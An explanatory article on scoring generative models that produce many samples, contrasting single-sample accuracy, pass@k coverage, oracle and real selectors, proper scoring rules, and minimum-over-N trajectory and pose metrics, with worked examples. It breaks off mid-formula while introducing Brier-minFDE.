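# Scoring generative AI from many samples without a perfect selector

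## What is measured when a model gives many samples

A generative model produces text, images, computer code, motion paths or other outputs by sampling at random from a probability distribution it has learned from data, so the same input can yield a different output each time. Researchers who evaluate such models often draw ten, a hundred or even ten thousand outputs for one input and then compute a score from them. There are several ways to compute it, and they can give very different scores. For example, the same set of outputs can score 40% by one method and 80% by another, with no mistake in either calculation.

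An evaluator gives a model an input, such as a maths problem, a bug report or the last few seconds of a pedestrian's walk, and draws samples, each of which is one output for that input. The evaluator then checks the samples against a reference. For the maths problem, this is a reference answer. For the bug report, it is usually a set of tests that a correct repair passes, and for the pedestrian, it is the path the pedestrian actually took. The evaluator normally has only one reference per input, even where several futures were possible.

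An evaluation that draws many samples from a model can measure any of three things. The first is whether the distribution behind the samples is right. For example, if it rains on 70% of days like today, about 70% of the sampled forecasts should show rain. The second is whether the pool of samples contains a good answer. The third is whether the user ends up with a good answer, which depends on both the model and whatever picks one sample from the pool. These are easy to confuse because a much better model tends to do better on all three. But a change in the sampling method can improve one result while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

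Weather forecasters faced a related problem long ago. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who maintain a guide to checking forecasts, cites a 1993 essay by Allan Murphy on what makes a forecast good. Murphy distinguished a forecast's consistency with the forecaster's own judgement, its quality (how well it matches what happened) and its value to somebody making a decision. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but hardly any value. A forecast that puts thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots scores poorly on most standard measures but may be very useful to whoever writes the public forecast. Murphy's list doesn't include getting one forecast right out of ten. Issuing ten forecasts doesn't help anyone if the forecaster only points to the correct one the next day.

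### Ten tasks with ten samples each

Suppose an evaluator draws ten samples from a model on each of ten tasks, and each sample is either correct or wrong. On each of four tasks, nine samples are correct. On each of another four, one is correct, and on the last two, none are. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to show how the main quantities differ.

| Tasks | Correct samples per task | Expected tasks solved by one random sample | Tasks with a correct sample in the pool | Tasks solved by majority vote if the wrong answers agree |
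|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 of 10 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 of 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 10 | 40 of 100 samples | 4 (40%) | 8 (80%) | 4 (40%) |

*Single-sample accuracy*, also called pass@1, is the expected share of tasks solved by one random sample. Here it is 40%, since 40 of the 100 samples are correct.

*Coverage* is the share of tasks for which at least one of k samples is correct, and researchers estimate it with the pass@k formula. Here, coverage is 80% at k = 10. A coverage figure always refers to a specific k, and at k = 1 it equals single-sample accuracy.

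Getting eight solved tasks out of this pool with certainty requires knowing which samples are correct. *Oracle selection* means choosing the best sample by looking at the reference answer or the observed outcome. In fields where errors vary in size, such as predicting where a car will go, oracle selection produces minimum-over-N metrics, which score only the sample closest to what happened.

A *selector* is any rule that a deployed system can use to choose one sample without seeing the reference, such as a vote, a learned judge or a proof checker. *Selected accuracy* is the share of tasks solved by the sample that a stated selector picks. The selector has to be stated because the pool determines coverage but not selected accuracy. In this pool, selected accuracy could be anywhere from 0% (every task has at least one wrong sample) to 80%.

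A majority vote returns the most common answer. It succeeds on the four tasks with nine correct samples, but fails on the four tasks with one correct sample if the nine wrong samples agree with each other. The total is then 40%, the same as drawing one sample, because the vote gains 0.4 of a task where the model is usually right and loses 0.4 of a task where the model is usually wrong.

Voting scores a little higher if the wrong answers differ from one another. One correct answer and nine different wrong ones make a ten-way tie, and a random tie-break picks the correct answer one time in ten, for a total of 44%. If two samples were correct and the other eight were all wrong in different ways, the correct answer would win the vote outright.

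Bay and Yearick (2026) work out the general case in *When More Sampling Hurts*. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so selected accuracy settles at the share of tasks where that answer is correct. When the most common answer to a task is wrong but the model can still produce the correct one, the vote's chance of success falls towards zero while coverage rises towards one.

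They also measured the gap on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using 256 samples per problem from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Single-sample accuracy was about 27%, the vote reached 45%, and coverage reached 88%. The correct answer made up more than half of the samples on only about 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where the model was usually wrong but its wrong answers were split among many alternatives.

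Tasks similar to those with a single correct sample in ten also occur in practice. *ScaleDiag* (2026) examines models that must find the right point to click on a computer screen. Oracle selection from eight samples raised average accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points over the model's single default prediction, depending on the model. A real selector, which took the most central of the eight proposed points, changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. On the items where the default prediction was wrong but the oracle selected a correct point, correct points often appeared only once or twice among the eight, too few to form a cluster that a geometric rule could detect.

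### The information that the oracle uses

The central problem with oracle selection is that it uses the reference answer, which is missing at deployment because a user who had it would not need the model.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) interpreted pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) pick the best of k samples. They noted that an autocomplete tool has no such oracle, because there are no tests for the code the programmer is about to write, and that it should show only one suggestion. On their 164 programming problems, a model called Codex-S solved 37.7% with one sample per problem and 77.5% when an oracle chose from 100 samples. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, which uses only the model's own probabilities,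 solved 44.5%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) splits the success of repeated sampling into coverage, the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves, and precision, how often one can identify the correct samples. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, accepts or rejects each candidate proof of a stated theorem, and the user can run it as well as the evaluator can. The user can therefore find a correct proof whenever the samples include one, so coverage equals performance. Without a reliable checker, coverage is only an upper bound on performance.

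It is not clear how many users have such a checker. Brown and colleagues count unit tests as one, and they report that repeated sampling raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) used a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, but did not give the selector the grading tests, using them only to score the result afterwards. This seems closer to ordinary use, because a programmer with a new bug rarely has a finished set of tests that the right repair must pass. Bay and Yearick also note that a wrong answer can still pass a finite set of tests.

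Sunkaraneni and colleagues report all three numbers. One attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, solved 67.0% of the 500 tasks. Eight attempts included a correct repair for 79.0%. A selector that used further model calls to criticise the candidate repairs and compare them in pairs reached 76.4%. The gap between coverage and selected accuracy was small here but large for the vote on MATH-500, and a reader could not have worked that out from the coverage figures alone (79% here and 88% on MATH-500).

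They also prove that coverage alone is not enough to guarantee a good selection. If exactly one of a hundred possible actions is bad and a model draws uniformly from all hundred, each sample is good 99% of the time. But the samples follow the same distribution whichever action is bad, so drawing a million more gives no hint about which one to avoid. A selector needs information from another source, such as running the code or checking a constraint.

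Higher coverage can even accompany worse results. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) examines predicting which position a particular person took on an issue. With Google's Gemini Flash, a method that has the model write varied candidates with a probability for each included the correct stance in the pool for 73.2% of targets. The system then picked it for only 34.8% of those, barely better than choosing at random among the nearly four distinct labels in the pool. A method that picks by agreement among the samples had coverage of just 33.8% but picked correctly for 81% of the covered targets. The high-coverage method therefore delivered the correct stance for about 25% of all targets, and the low-coverage method for about 27%. An evaluator who reported only coverage would have ranked the first method far ahead.

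### Scoring the distribution itself

None of these figures measures whether the model's distribution is right. That may not matter much for a maths problem, where there is one correct answer and the ideal distribution puts all the probability on it, but it matters a great deal for predicting tomorrow's weather. Statisticians have separate tools to measure it.

A *scoring rule* is a function that takes a predicted distribution and the outcome that then occurred, and gives back a number. Lower is better in most recent work, though Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, an influential treatment, use the opposite convention, so it is worth checking before comparing formulas. One outcome says little about a distribution. The useful quantity is the expected score: write S(P, Q) for the average score of prediction P when outcomes really follow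 distribution Q. The rule is *proper* if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

so that no prediction does better on average than the true distribution. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, so that every other prediction does worse.

The oldest example is the Brier score. For a yes/no event it is the squared error of the stated probability: (q − y)², where q is the probability that the forecaster states and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70% and is wondering what number to announce. If the announcement is q, the forecaster expects a score of

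0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term is zero when q = 0.7 and positive otherwise. So a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 50% or 90% has 0.25, and a forecast of 100% has 0.30. The same algebra works for any belief, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. The remaining 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and no choice of q removes it.

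Small changes to the formula can remove this property. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013), a study of forecasts of extreme temperatures, warns that rules which look equivalent at first sight may lack it. For instance, if the absolute error replaces the square, the expected score becomes 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so the forecaster who believes 70% does best by announcing 100%.

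Brier (1950) had this kind of gaming in mind when he proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complaining that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system" instead of studying the weather. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. In a worked example with rain on three of ten occasions, the actual forecasts scored 0.19, while announcing 30% every time would have scored 0.42. That constant forecast is *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, but it scores worse because the Brier score also rewards distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

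The difference between proper and strictly proper scoring rules is easiest to see in a score that uses only part of the prediction. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, uses the squared distance between the outcome and the mean of the predicted distribution. Its expected value is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared gap between the predicted and true means. The score is proper because no prediction does better in expectation than the true distribution, but it is not strictly proper because every other distribution with the same mean does equally well. For example, forecasts of 20 degrees give or take one and 20 degrees give or take fifteen get identical scores, whereas a strictly proper rule would separate them.

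More than one scoring rule is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to suit the application. Outcomes with many coordinates, such as a path through space, need a rule other than the Brier score, and the usual candidate is the energy score.

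The rain example also shows that coverage says little about how accurate a model's probabilities are. Suppose that, for a day with a 70% chance of rain, one model produces seven wet samples out of ten and another produces only one. Both pools contain the correct outcome whether or not it rains, so both have perfect coverage. If the share of wet samples is treated as the stated probability of rain, the expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.57.

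## Why scoring only the closest sample rewards spread

The two rain models tied on coverage, but when there are few enough samples for misses to occur, the model with the wrong probabilities often scores higher if only the best sample counts.

### From training loss to metric

If y is the observed outcome, x₁ to x_N are the samples and d is a distance, the *minimum-over-N loss* is

min(d(y, x₁), d(y, x₂), …, d(y, x_N)).

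Its best-known use is in trajectory prediction, where a model forecasts the path of a car or pedestrian as a list of positions at successive moments. In the minADE metric, d is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over all the moments. In minFDE, d is the distance between the final positions only.

Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, trace the idea of scoring only the closest sample to a 2016 paper by Fan, Su and Guibas on generating 3D shapes as clouds of points. Trajectory researchers then adopted it as a training loss called *variety loss*. If half the cars at a junction go straight on and half turn right, a model that minimises the squared error of one predicted path predicts the average of the two paths, which runs over the kerb. If only the closest of many samples counts, the model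 can send some samples each way.

The developers of Social GAN, a 2018 model of pedestrian movement, trained it partly with this loss and also used the minimum to compare it with earlier models. Many others did the same, arguing that the average error is less suitable when several futures are possible. Thiede and Brahma objected that the comparison can favour models trained on the same loss, and they could find no theoretical analysis of it. According to *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022), the metric is also popular because it puts models that output one path on the same scale as models that output several. Driving benchmarks typically use six paths, according to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026). The formulas below follow that paper in writing the number of paths as K instead of N.

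### A junction with two outcomes

Suppose a car goes straight on with probability p and turns with probability 1 − p. A model draws K independent samples, each of which goes straight with probability q. The error is 0 if at least one sample matches what the car does and 1 otherwise, so the expected error is one minus the expected coverage.

If the car goes straight, the model misses only when all K samples turn, which has probability (1 − q)^K. If the car turns, the model misses only when all K samples go straight, which has probability q^K. Weighting the two cases by how often they happen gives

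L(q) = p(1 − q)^K + (1 − p)q^K.

For two or more samples, the lowest point is where the derivative is zero, that is, where p(1 − q)^(K−1) = (1 − p)q^(K−1). Rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(K−1)).

The left side is the model's odds of going straight, and p/(1 − p) is the true odds. So the best-scoring odds are the (K − 1)th root of the true odds, which makes them closer to even than the true odds when there are three or more samples. If p = 0.9, the true odds are 9 to 1, but the best-scoring odds are 3 to 1 with three samples and about 1.55 to 1 with six.

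| Samples (K) | Best-scoring q | Misses at the true q of 0.9 | Misses at the best-scoring q | Misses for a coin toss (q = 0.5) | Chance that one sample is right at the best-scoring q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 18% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 25% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 12.5% | 70% |
| 6 | 0.61 | 5.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 59% |
| 20 | 0.53 | 1.2% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 52% |

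With six samples, the accurate model misses 5.3% of the time and the best-scoring model 0.8%, yet a single sample from the accurate model is right 82% of the time, compared with 59% for the best-scoring model. A coin toss, which uses no information about the junction, misses only 1.6% of the time with six samples, and it misses less often than the accurate model with four or more.

This happens because the accurate model produces far more straight samples than it needs. When the car goes straight, the model misses only if all six samples turn, which has a one in a million chance. Nearly all its misses come when the car turns, because there is a 53% chance that all six samples go straight. Moving some probability from going straight to turning sharply reduces that 53% and barely raises the chance of a miss when the car goes straight.

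With one sample, the score rewards concentrating on the likeliest outcome. The formula becomes L(q) = p − (2p − 1)q, which falls as q rises whenever p is above one half, so the best choice is q = 1. Here, always predicting the likeliest outcome misses 10% of the time, while sampling with the true probabilities misses 18%. The forecaster in the absolute-error example announced a 100% chance of rain because of this same expression.

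With two samples, the formula becomes p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is the expected Brier score, so the minimum over two samples is strictly proper at this junction. *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score* (Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull, 2024) proves how the best q depends on the number of samples, K, when there are two outcomes. With one sample, the score favours certainty. With two, the best q equals p. With three or more, it lies between p and one half (unless p is already one half), and it approaches one half as K grows.

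The exception for two samples no longer holds when there are three outcomes. Suppose the car goes straight with probability 60%, turns right with 30% and turns left with 10%. The expected loss with two samples is the sum of p(1 − q)² over the three outcomes, where p is the true probability of an outcome and q is the model's. A model that matches the true probabilities has an expected loss of 0.324. A model that leaves out the rarest outcome, giving two thirds to going straight and one third to turning right, has a lower expected loss of 0.300.

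Averaging the error over all the samples, instead of taking the smallest, doesn't solve the problem either. Shahroudi and colleagues prove that the average displacement error is improper, using outcomes that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the outcomes have standard deviation σ, samples from the true distribution miss the outcome by 1.13σ on average, but samples that are all placed at the mean miss it by only 0.80σ. The reason is clearest for squared error. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected average squared error into three parts: the squared gap between the predicted and true means, the variance of the outcomes and the variance of the samples. Because of the third part, any variation among the samples adds to the error, even when it matches the variation in the real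 outcomes.

### The square root of the true density

For a quantity that varies continuously, such as how far a car travels in the next five seconds, Thiede and Brahma prove that the distribution with the lowest expected loss over many samples is approximately the square root of the true density, rescaled so that the total probability is one. If a car is nine times as likely to end up near one point as near another, the best-scoring model makes it only three times as likely.

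Their proof divides the range of outcomes into narrow bins of equal width. If the model gives a bin probability P, about KP of the K samples land in it. These samples share the width of the bin, so the distance from an outcome in that bin to the nearest sample is roughly proportional to 1/(KP). If outcomes fall in bin i with true probability p_i, the expected loss is then proportional to the sum of

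p_i / P_i

over all the bins. The probabilities must add up to one, so raising one P_i means lowering another. At the best allocation, moving a little probability from one bin to another makes no difference, which requires p_i/P_i² to be the same in every bin. So P_i is proportional to the square root of p_i.

Thiede and Brahma checked this on a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. They raised its density to various powers, drew 256 samples from each version and measured how far each of 50,000 true outcomes was from its nearest sample. The loss was lowest at a power of 0.5, which widens the standard deviation to 1.41.

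They also trained a small neural network with the loss to test whether a model would reach this optimum. The distribution it learned was too wide, and squaring its density brought it closer to the true distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, fell from 0.128 to 0.019.

### How the result depends on dimension

The proof covers only one dimension. Thiede and Brahma add that the result holds in any number of dimensions as long as the expected distance to the nearest sample shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

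That condition holds on a line but already fails in a plane. If 100 points cover a square evenly, halving the typical distance to the nearest point takes 400 points, not 200. In d dimensions it takes 2^d times as many points, so the distance shrinks as K^(−1/d). The expected loss is then proportional to the integral of p(x) × P(x)^(−1/d), where p is the true density and P is the model's. The same balancing argument now requires p(x)/P(x)^((d+1)/d) to be constant, so that

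P(x) is proportional to p(x)^(d/(d+1)).

The exponent is 1/2 (a square root) in one dimension, 2/3 in two and 10/11 in ten, so the distortion shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The minFDE metric compares end points in a plane, so its exponent is 2/3, and a ninefold difference in density becomes 4.3-fold, compared with threefold in one dimension. For a path of twelve positions in the plane, which has 24 coordinates, the exponent is 0.96 and the distortion is very small.

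Research on optimal quantization supports this formula. Quantization means choosing n points so that a random outcome is, on average, as close as possible to the nearest one, a problem that arises in signal compression. *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions* (Pronzato and Zhigljavsky, 2026) restates Zador's classic theorem that, as n grows, the density of the best points becomes proportional to p^(d/(d+s)), where s is the power to which the error measure raises the distance. Plain distance has s = 1, which gives the exponent above. Squared distance gives d/(d+2), as in *Quantizing Multiple Sources to a Common Cluster Center* (2020).

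Zador's theorem covers deliberately placed points, whereas a generative model draws its samples at random. The exponent seems to be the same for both. Zhou and colleagues studied simulators of how one car follows another. Researchers sometimes choose such a simulator's settings by how close its best run comes to a recorded drive. Assuming normally distributed outcomes and squared error, they found that with unlimited runs the best-scoring standard deviation is √(1 + 2/d) times the true one. Raising a normal density to the power d/(d+2) widens it by exactly this factor. In one dimension the factor is 1.732, and their numerical search with 10,000 to 100,000 runs found 1.731 to 1.732.

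### Few samples and many samples

These formulas all describe the limit of very many samples. With few samples, scoring only the closest one can reward too little spread. For a one-dimensional normal distribution with a true standard deviation of 1, Zhou and colleagues found that the standard deviation that scored best was 0.55 with two samples, 0.95 with five, 1.275 with twenty and 1.325 with a hundred. A sample far from the centre is usually far from the outcome too, so when there are only two samples, both do best near the centre.

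In high dimensions this phase lasts much longer, because two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. Suppose the outcome is at distance r from the centre. A sample at distance a from the centre, in a random direction, is then about √(r² + a²) from the outcome, while a sample at the centre is only r away. Moving samples outwards helps only if there are so many that one lies in nearly the same direction as the outcome. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky prove that the number required grows exponentially with the dimension. For samples on a sphere, the best radius shrinks to zero if the number of samples grows more slowly than exponentially.

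Drawing more samples therefore changes which model scores best, whereas it normally makes an estimate less noisy without changing the quantity being estimated. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 1,200 dimensions, about the size of their recorded drives. The best-scoring standard deviation rose by more than 130% between 10 and 2,000 runs, even though its limit as the number of runs grows is only 0.08% above the true value.

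One of Thiede and Brahma's experiments seems to conflict with this. They repeated their search with a ten-dimensional distribution and reported a best power close to 0.5 even for few samples, which would mean a distribution 41% too wide. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky have an exact formula for squared distance and samples on a sphere. For 256 samples in ten dimensions, it gives a best radius of about 77% of the outcomes' average distance from the centre. The two set-ups are not identical, but the results conflict on whether samples should be spread more or less widely than the outcomes. The formula is proven, so the experiment is more likely to be wrong.

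Real trajectory models may still learn too much spread. A path may have 24 coordinates, but they don't vary independently, and most of the uncertainty may be about which way the car goes and how fast. On recorded highway traffic, Thiede and Brahma found that squaring the learned density was close to the best correction, perhaps because cars in a lane differ mainly in how far along the road they are. Where the possible manoeuvres are far apart, as at a junction, missing one of them adds much more error than being slightly off within it, so the two-outcome calculation is probably the better guide.

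As the number of samples grows, the metric eventually stops distinguishing between models. Shahroudi and colleagues prove that the minimum error tends to zero for any forecast that covers every possible outcome, so the accurate model and the coin toss both approach a perfect score.

### Scoring a set or scoring a distribution

A good defence of the metric is that its users may not want a distribution. A driving system might ask for six paths and prepare a safe response to each. It then needs one of the six to be close to the car's actual path, so six copies of the most likely path would be a poor answer even if that path has a 90% chance. At the junction, the ideal set contains one straight path and one turning path. One of them always matches what the car does, though the set doesn't show how likely each path is. The minimum is a sensible score for a set like this. The objection that it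 is improper doesn't apply, because propriety is a property of scores for distributions.

Knoche and colleagues first train a model to predict a distribution, without regard to any benchmark metric, and then compute the set from it. For minFDE, they draw many end points from the predicted distribution and adjust the K reported end points by gradient descent (many small steps, each reducing the error) to minimize the average distance from a drawn point to the nearest reported one.

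The best set of predictions depends on the metric. By their account, minFDE rewards placing several end points close together where the car is most likely to go, because this further reduces the smallest distance to the true end point. The miss rate, another common metric, rewards spacing them out. Argoverse 2, a driving benchmark, counts a miss when no predicted end point is within two metres of the true one, so a second point in the same small area adds little.

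Computing the set from the distribution also makes the minimum a proper score for that distribution. If outcomes follow the predicted distribution, no other set of six has a lower expected error, so no other prediction can do better on average. But the score is not strictly proper. A forecast of 90% straight and 10% turning leads to the same two paths as a forecast of 60% straight and 40% turning, so both get the same score.

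So whether the defence works depends on how the samples are used. Thiede and Brahma describe planners that use the samples to estimate how likely another vehicle is to be at each point, then look for the route with the lowest chance of a collision. Such a planner needs a distribution, and with samples from the model that scores best at K = 6, it would estimate a 39% chance of a turn instead of 10%. It might then brake for cars that nearly always go straight on.

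When the planner uses a whole set of paths, it has to avoid every false path that crosses the vehicle's own lane, but five such paths don't worsen the score if the sixth is right. Scores for sets of different sizes also aren't comparable, which undermines the idea of putting single-path and multi-path models on one scale. At the junction, a model that always predicts going straight misses 10% of the time with its one path, while a model that chooses each of six paths by coin toss misses 1.6% of the time.

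For users who need probabilities, Thiede and Brahma recommend reporting the average log-likelihood alongside the minimum. It measures how much probability density the model gave to the actual position of the car or pedestrian at each moment. It penalises a distribution that is too wide, but it scores each moment separately, so it doesn't measure whether the positions form a plausible path. Shahroudi and colleagues instead propose the energy score, which is strictly proper and applies to whole paths.

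## Effects on rankings of motion and pose models

Shahroudi and colleagues rescored existing models on ETH/UCY, a set of pedestrian recordings from five scenes, to find out whether the energy score would change which models look best. *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearly all work on pedestrian forecasting uses these recordings. A model normally sees 3.2 seconds of each person's walk and draws 20 samples of the next 4.8 seconds.

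Shahroudi and colleagues sampled each of three trained models (STGCNN, PECNet and SGCN) in three ways. Random sampling makes independent draws from the model's distribution. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling spaces the draws evenly. NPSN uses a neural network that learns where to put the samples. Each cell below gives the average minADE, then the average energy score, and lower is better for both.

| Model | Random | Evenly spaced | Learned sampler |
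|---|---|---|---|
| STGCNN | 0.45 / 0.98 | 0.38 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.96 |
| PECNet | 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.31 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.87 |
| SGCN | 0.35 / 0.82 | 0.29 / 0.76 | 0.21 / 0.76 |

With random sampling, PECNet has the lowest minADE but SGCN has the lowest energy score. The learned sampler increases this disagreement, cutting STGCNN's minADE by 38% but its energy score by only 2%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because even a perfect forecast has an energy score above zero, but the ranking also depends on the metric. STGCNN with the learned sampler has a slightly lower minADE than SGCN with evenly spaced samples (0.28 against 0.29) but a much higher energy score (0.96 against 0.76).

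The learned sampler lowered STGCNN's minADE in all five scenes, but in three of them it gave a worse energy score than plain random sampling. For SGCN, evenly spaced samples had a better energy score than the learned sampler in three scenes, but by 0.03 at most, so the two are probably about equally good. For PECNet, the learned sampler improved both scores. So the learned sampler sometimes improves the forecast as a whole, but you can't tell from minADE when it does.

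The number of samples can also change a ranking. *Distribution-aware Evaluation of Multimodal Trajectory Predictions with Energy Score*, an earlier workshop paper by Shahroudi and Kull, evaluates forecasts of artificial paths generated by a known random process. The minFDE of the correct forecast fell from 0.020 with 50 samples to 0.004 with 300, while its energy score barely changed (0.107 to 0.105). A forecast with too little variance had a minFDE of 0.008 with 300 samples, better than the correct forecast's 0.011 with 100.

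### Too little spread in human poses

A photograph leaves a person's 3D pose ambiguous, because an arm pointing towards the camera can look much like one pointing away, and some joints may be hidden. Many models therefore produce a set of candidate poses. The usual score is minMPJPE (minimum mean per joint position error), the average distance between predicted and true joints in the candidate closest to the truth.

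Pierzchlewicz, Cotton and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Hypothesis 3D Human Pose Estimation Metrics Favor Miscalibrated Distributions*, began with a simulation in which the true poses followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every dimension. The model already had the correct mean, so they fitted only its standard deviation, choosing the value that gave the lowest minMPJPE. They repeated this for different numbers of dimensions and samples. More samples raised the chosen value, eventually past 0.5, and more dimensions lowered it. At 45 dimensions and 200 samples, which they consider equivalent to real pose estimation, it was below 0.5, so the fitted distribution was overconfident. It had a lower minMPJPE than the true distribution but a worse log-likelihood. This is the high-dimensional case described earlier, in which taking the minimum rewards too little spread,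 rather than too much as at the junction.

They then checked two published pose models, one from 2019 and one from 2021. For each joint, they drew 200 samples, took the median position and measured how far the samples and the true joint were from it. In a calibrated model, half of the true joints fall within the distance that contains half of the samples, 90% fall within the distance that contains 90% of the samples, and so on. Both models were overconfident, as the simulation had predicted.

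This alone doesn't show that the metric caused the overconfidence, since the two models could be overconfident for other reasons. In a more controlled experiment on Human3.6M, a standard dataset for this task, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues took an older model that predicts one pose per image and, without changing it, made samples by adding random noise to its prediction. When they set the noise level to minimise minMPJPE, the samples scored well on that metric but were miscalibrated. Setting it by likelihood improved calibration but raised minMPJPE.

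Both versions had a minMPJPE in the same range as the two published models, even though they used the same noise level for every image. Their predictions therefore could not show which joints were hidden or ambiguous in a particular photograph, which is the main reason to predict several poses. A competitive minMPJPE is thus little evidence that a model can identify which parts of a pose are uncertain.

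Their own model, cGNF, is a normalizing flow, a network that converts simple random noise into poses through reversible steps. This lets it calculate the probability density of any pose, so it can learn by maximising the likelihood of the true poses. It was well calibrated, and its minMPJPE was still close to the best of the time. It was also more accurate than earlier models on hidden joints.

For models that only produce samples, they suggest looking for the lowest minMPJPE among well-calibrated models. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model with the wrong mean can still be calibrated if its samples spread widely enough to match its errors.

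### Samples that don't affect the score

*Social-Implicit* (Mohamed, Zhu and colleagues) compared pedestrian forecasts whose samples were mostly near the true path with forecasts whose samples were mostly far from it. The minimum errors were the same as long as the closest sample was equally close, even though a planner that has to steer around the pedestrian would treat the two forecasts very differently.

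The leading models on ETH/UCY differed by only about 1 cm in minADE. Errors in the recorded positions or one lucky sample could produce a difference that small. An evaluator could also lower a model's minADE by a centimetre by running it several times and keeping the best result.

The log-likelihood, which Thiede and Brahma recommended as a supplement, takes all the samples into account, but many models don't provide a probability density. For those models, the evaluator has to estimate one by placing a small bump of probability around each sample and adding the bumps. Mohamed and colleagues found that with few samples the result depends on the shape of the bump.

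They propose two other measures instead. Both fit a mixture of normal distributions to the samples at each moment. The Average Mahalanobis Distance (AMD) is the distance from the true position to the centre of the fitted distribution, measured in standard deviations. A model could lower its AMD just by spreading its samples very widely, so they add the Average Maximum Eigenvalue (AMV), which is the variance in the direction where the samples vary most. They rank models by the average of the two.

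This average responds to shifts in the samples, but it isn't a proper score. Suppose the true position is normally distributed around the predicted centre, with a standard deviation of σ metres in each direction, and the forecast has a standard deviation of s. The expected AMD is 1.25σ/s and the AMV is s², so the best-scoring forecast minimises

1.25σ/s + s².

Setting the derivative to zero gives s³ = 0.63σ. If σ is 0.1 metres, the best s is about 0.4 metres, four times the correct value. If σ is 2 metres, the best s is about 1.1 metres, roughly half the correct value. The best s also depends on the unit of length, because AMV changes with the unit and AMD does not.

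### Scenes that no sample contains

When several people or cars are in view, each sample is a forecast of the whole scene. Weng and colleagues point out that the standard metrics nevertheless choose the best sample separately for each person. If e(n, k) is the error for person n in sample k, and there are N people, the two ways of scoring are

- per person: (1/N) × the sum over n of [the smallest e(n, k) over all k]
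- joint: the smallest over all k of [(1/N) × the sum over n of e(n, k)]

The per-person score can combine one pedestrian's path from the third sample with a neighbour's path from the eighth, producing a scene the model never predicted.

The supplement to *Joint Metrics Matter* gives an example of predictions for two people by MemoNet, a model that led the field on per-person errors. The errors for the two people were 0.85 and 1.62 metres in one sample, and 1.31 and 0.26 in another. Choosing the better sample for each person separately gives an average error of 0.56 metres, but the better complete scene averages 0.79. MemoNet often sent people who were clearly walking together off in different directions, and the per-person score didn't penalise this.

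The gap between per-person and whole-group scores can grow quickly with the size of the group. Suppose ten friends are about to turn left or right together, with equal probability, and a model's samples set each person's direction by a separate coin toss. With 20 samples, each person almost certainly has a correct path in at least one, but the chance that any sample is correct for all ten people is only about 2%. A second model that uses one coin toss for the whole group has the same expected per-person score, but almost certainly produces a sample that is correct for everyone.

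Across the models Weng and colleagues tested with 20 samples, joint errors were often about twice the per-person errors. They also added the joint error to the training loss of an existing model, AgentFormer. This gave joint errors 7% below the previous best on ETH/UCY and reduced the rate of predicted collisions by 16%, which suggests that earlier models' training loss was part of the problem.

Joint metrics prevent the mixing of samples, but as *JACoP* (2026) notes, they still mainly reflect the best sample. They also share the other faults of minimum-based metrics. A scene with ten people has ten times as many coordinates as a single path, so with only 20 samples a joint minimum is more likely to reward too little spread, as in the pose simulation. Weng and colleagues partly address these problems by counting collisions over all the samples as well as in the best one. This check doesn't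 need a reference, because a forecast in which people walk through each other is wrong whatever happens next.

### Asking for a confidence with each path

Driving benchmarks responded to some of these problems by asking for a confidence with each of the six paths. The main metric of Argoverse 2 is Brier-minFDE. It finds the path whose end point is closest to the true one and adds a penalty to its error in metres:

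Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − q)²,

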